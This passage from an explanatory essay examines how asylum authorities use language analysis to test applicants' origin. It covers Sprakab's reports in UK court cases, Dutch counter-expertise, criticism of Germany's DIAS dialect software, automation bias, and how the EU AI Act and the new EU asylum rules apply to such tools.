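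The woman lost partly because she didn't know ordinary Bajuni words, such as those for a water store and a village elder. The judges found this consistent with Sprakab's evidence. She said she had spent years in a refugee camp in Mombasa, and Nurse wrote that many young Bajuni had come out of such camps speaking mainly Swahili. If he was right, the camp could explain both her accent and the missing words, so they would not confirm each other. But a Sprakab analyst who had worked in the camp testified that it was sealed off from Kenyan society.

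The tribunal advised that Sprakab's reports deserved considerable weight, though the company was not infallible. Both sides should receive the recordings, and Sprakab's staff could normally remain anonymous. If a clear and detailed report expressed certainty or near-certainty, "little more will be required" to decide whether an applicant had the history she claimed.

### MN and KY

Two cases soon showed the risk in that last piece of guidance. A man and a woman, known as MN and KY, said they came from Mogadishu and belonged to a minority clan. Sprakab linked both to Kenya. The same judge heard both appeals, wrote that KY was "caught by" the earlier ruling, and treated that ruling as binding on MN too. The Scottish appeal court overturned both decisions, and in 2014 the Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeals.

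Sprakab wrote its report on KY after an 18-minute telephone call. It placed her speech "with certainty" in Kenya and "with certainty" not in Somalia. The first analyst, identified only as EA20, was born in Mogadishu, had left Somalia in 1990 and had a law degree. EA20 had done 476 analyses, but how many were correct is unknown.

Lord Carnwath objected to the extra weight that the guidance gave to expressions of certainty. He wrote that what matters is the strength of the reasoning and expertise behind opinions, not "the confidence with which they are expressed". He also wanted the tribunal to look further into how Sprakab's analysts knew where people use a particular dialect, because their reports often didn't explain this.

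He also limited what the analysts could comment on. Sprakab had written that KY's knowledge of her home area "sounds rehearsed for the occasion", and the government's lawyers conceded that Sprakab's staff had shown no expertise for such comments. An analyst with that expertise may point out what an applicant fails to know, but a language expert should not judge whether the applicant is generally believable. This is relevant to Germany's dialect software, DIAS, because BAMF also treats its results as a first sign of whether an applicant's account is credible.

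The court was more lenient about anonymity. Sprakab said that disgruntled applicants had threatened its analysts and that one had stopped working for it as a result. A person is normally entitled to know who is testifying against her, but here the company, its methods and the analysts' qualifications were known, and the tribunal could obtain the names. The court still wanted tribunals to check that anonymity remained necessary and caused no unfairness in the particular case. It suggested that Sprakab might have to disclose each time a court or tribunal had rejected an analyst's conclusions. Those rejections would be a useful warning sign but would not give an error rate.

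KY won her appeal because the government had no other evidence against her, and MN's case went back to the tribunal. The Supreme Court still accepted Sprakab's expertise and method unless the evidence in a particular case showed otherwise. The Court's suggestions for new guidance did not include testing analysts on speakers of known origin.

It did say it was "essential" for the government to give the recording to the applicant's expert. According to Matras, the Home Office has often been unable or reluctant to do so since 2020, sometimes even when a tribunal has ordered it.

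### The Dutch second opinion

In the Netherlands, an applicant can answer the immigration service's language report with a counter-report from her own expert. The expert may analyse the service's recording, make a new one, or do both. Dutch judges treat the service's report as expert advice to the government, so an applicant who has only her own word against it is in a weak position.

If the two experts name different origins, judges have to choose between them. In the eight Dutch cases where the truth later became known, most of the counter-experts had done worse than the service. Experts for applicants may also face stricter requirements. Matras cites the linguist Peter Patrick, who observed that in some countries these experts must qualify as expert witnesses, while the linguists who write the government's reports need not.

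The second expert would need more than the printout to assess a software result. Sprakab's reports listed the sounds and words the analysts relied on, so Kumbuka and Nurse could criticise the analysis, whereas a DIAS report gives only percentages. The applicant's linguist could listen to the recording, but two minutes of someone describing a picture may be too little for a confident opinion.

### The objections to DIAS

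EU law sets some limits on tests in asylum cases. A Hungarian office had refused asylum to a Nigerian man who said he was gay, after a psychologist gave him personality tests, including one that involved drawing a person in the rain. In *F v Bevándorlási és Állampolgársági Hivatal* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that an office may not base its decision solely on an expert's report or treat it as binding. The expert's methods must also be reliable enough by international scientific standards. Nobody seems to have tested DIAS against this ruling.

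Manzotti's main legal objection is that BAMF holds applicants to a higher standard than its own software. BAMF's instructions require use of the software when an applicant's identity and nationality are not proved, certain or beyond doubt, a stricter standard than "more likely than not". Yet BAMF accepts evidence from the software, which, by Manzotti's reading of the official figures, is wrong about roughly one applicant in five.

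The comparison is partly unfair, because those instructions govern when to run a test, not when to refuse a claim, and it can be reasonable to test a claim that is probably true. Her argument is much stronger when applied to the decision itself. German and EU law accept that refugees often can't produce a passport, so a missing one should not count heavily against them. If an officer then refuses a claim mainly because the software contradicted it, a fairly weak test has outweighed testimony that might otherwise have been enough. Manzotti found no clear guidance on how much weight the result should have.

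In her analysis of DIAS on Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Juliane Beck relies on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. She doubts that BAMF processes applicants' data fairly, partly because it last checked its training recordings properly in 2023 and has bought no new ones. The recordings' age is probably the smaller problem, since dialects rarely change much in three years. She also sees a risk of discrimination against people whose speech is hardest to classify, such as those from border regions. BAMF can't exempt them in advance, because it uses the software when it doubts where someone comes from.

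Her third objection concerns the right to an effective remedy. Applicants receive only basic information about the test. They may dispute the result at the interview, but they can't find out how the software classified their speech or how much the result influenced the decision. BAMF could not tell Beck precisely how its officers weigh the result.

This may help explain why she found no pending court cases about DIAS in June 2026, almost nine years after its introduction. An applicant who can't show that the report affected the refusal has little basis for a court challenge. The absence of cases is therefore poor evidence that the software works well.

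The refugee organisation PRO ASYL says in a 2026 statement, *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern*, that BAMF has refused to release even the pictures that applicants describe, in case people use them to cheat. The worry is reasonable for pictures still in use, but BAMF could replace old pictures and then publish them.

### BAMF's reply

BAMF gives the same answer as it does to criticism of the software's accuracy, which is that a result is only an indication, people make the decisions and applicants can respond. Riemer, Rau and Schalast (2026), in *Registration of the asylum application*, report that BAMF's internal guidelines also forbid officers to grant or refuse protection solely because of a result.

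The rule against relying on the result alone matches the 2018 judgment, and the chance to respond has some value. An applicant might explain that her mother is Iraqi, which a careful officer could check with a few questions. But if the software has made a mistake, she can only repeat that she comes from Damascus.

Riemer and colleagues also give figures that favour the software. In the first half of 2024, BAMF used it 2,431 times, and 91% of the results supported the applicant's account. Even if every contradiction was a mistake and only 90% of applicants were truthful, the software wrongly contradicted no more than about 10% of the truthful ones, compared with 15% in the earlier example. However, staff again enter these figures by hand, and the figures don't show how many false claims the software missed.

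### How far officials follow a machine's answer

Whether BAMF's reply is convincing depends on what officers do with a contradiction, and no published study has measured this for DIAS. According to Verfassungsblog, BAMF does not specifically train its staff about automation bias (the tendency to trust a computer too much) or selective adherence (following advice mainly when it fits one's prejudices).

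The Sprakab cases give some indirect evidence that officials may defer to a machine's output. KY's first judge noted that nobody had contradicted the experts and adopted their comments on her knowledge of Somalia, although they had shown no expertise on the subject. If a legally trained judge can defer in this way to a report that gives reasons, a busy officer might do the same with a percentage. Because the applicants in these cases had won their appeals, the cases show that such deference happens but not how common it is.

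In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction to use in a decision and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In one experiment they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whatever its source, but this did not happen in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful.

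These results are evidence against the idea that officials trust computers blindly, but nobody in the experiments was deciding an asylum claim. Officers could also follow DIAS too closely without trusting it more than they would trust a linguist.

BAMF could measure how much the software's reports affect decisions without knowing where anyone comes from. For six months, it could run the software on every applicant but show officers only a randomly chosen half of the reports. Suppose that, among applicants whom the software contradicted, the office refused 40% of those whose report the officer saw and 25% of those whose report stayed hidden. The reports would then have caused about 15 extra refusals for every hundred contradictions that officers saw. This would show whether "only an indication" is an accurate description, though not whether the extra refusals were right.

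### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts many of these tools in its high-risk category. For migration authorities, the category includes polygraphs and similar tools, as well as systems that help to examine asylum applications, including those that assess the reliability of evidence. The Act's ban on software that infers emotions covers workplaces and schools, so a migration authority may use a lie detector if other laws allow it and the tool meets the high-risk requirements.

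DIAS seems to belong in the asylum category, because officers use it to test what applicants say about their origin. BAMF argues that people make the decisions, but that would not remove DIAS from the category. The European Commission published draft guidance on the classification in May 2026, and the law firms Cuatrecasas and Addleshaw Goddard both report that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of human involvement.

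BAMF might have a better argument under an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work, since officers use the results to prepare questions. But according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the exemption has strict conditions and does not cover profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Inferring someone's origin from a voice recording looks a lot like profiling.

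The Act would require several things of a high-risk dialect program:

| Subject | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | An appropriate level for the purpose, which the provider must state in the instructions for use |
| Data | Relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data, as free of errors as possible |
| Human oversight | Competent, trained staff who know about automation bias and can disregard the output |
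| Information | Telling people that the authority uses such a system in decisions about them |
| Explanation | On request, an account of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects someone |

The last of these would partly address Beck's complaint about remedies, because a refused applicant could ask what part the software had played. The accuracy duty is weaker because the Act sets no minimum figure, and a provider could state "85%" without making clear how many truthful applicants the software would contradict. The data rules might force the provider to say more about the speakers in its tests.

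The EU has postponed these duties for asylum and migration systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Systems that public authorities already use may have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then. DIAS could therefore run for several more years without meeting the new requirements, though it is unclear whether retraining its models would count as a significant change.

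The German interior ministry has drafted a law that would let migration authorities develop AI with data from their own case files. PRO ASYL points out that the draft is inconsistent. It rules out using the analysis of past cases to assess individuals, but its explanatory notes discuss tools that would help officers examine individual applications. Such tools could learn from past decisions without anybody checking whether those decisions were right.

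### Establishing nationality under the new asylum rules

Since 12 June 2026, EU countries have screened many new arrivals under common rules before their asylum procedure begins. Officials record an "indication" of each person's nationality and note whether the person declared it or the authorities confirmed it. They may use identity documents, biometric data, and any information the person gives them or they obtain from her. Manzotti notes that the rules never mention language analysis but that the last category is broad enough to include it.

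The distinction between declared and confirmed nationality is sensible, but it could give a dialect report too much weight. A result that fits an applicant's story doesn't confirm her nationality, because dialects cross borders.

The nationality officials record affects which procedure an applicant goes through. People from countries whose nationals receive protection in 20% of cases or fewer generally go into a faster border procedure, and so do those who conceal their nationality. If officials record a Sudanese woman as Egyptian because the software has no model of Sudanese Arabic and Egyptian was the closest match, she may have to argue her case at the border as an Egyptian, with fewer safeguards.

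Under the new rules on who qualifies for protection, which followed on 1 July, an applicant who lacks documents still need not supply further evidence if she has made a genuine effort to support her claim, has explained what is missing, and is generally credible. Her account must also be coherent and must not conflict with the available information. An officer might treat a dialect report that contradicts her account as conflicting information, and then demand proof she doesn't have. If the office rejects her claim as unfounded in the faster procedure, an appeal won't automatically stop her deportation, though she can ask a court to let her stay until it decides.
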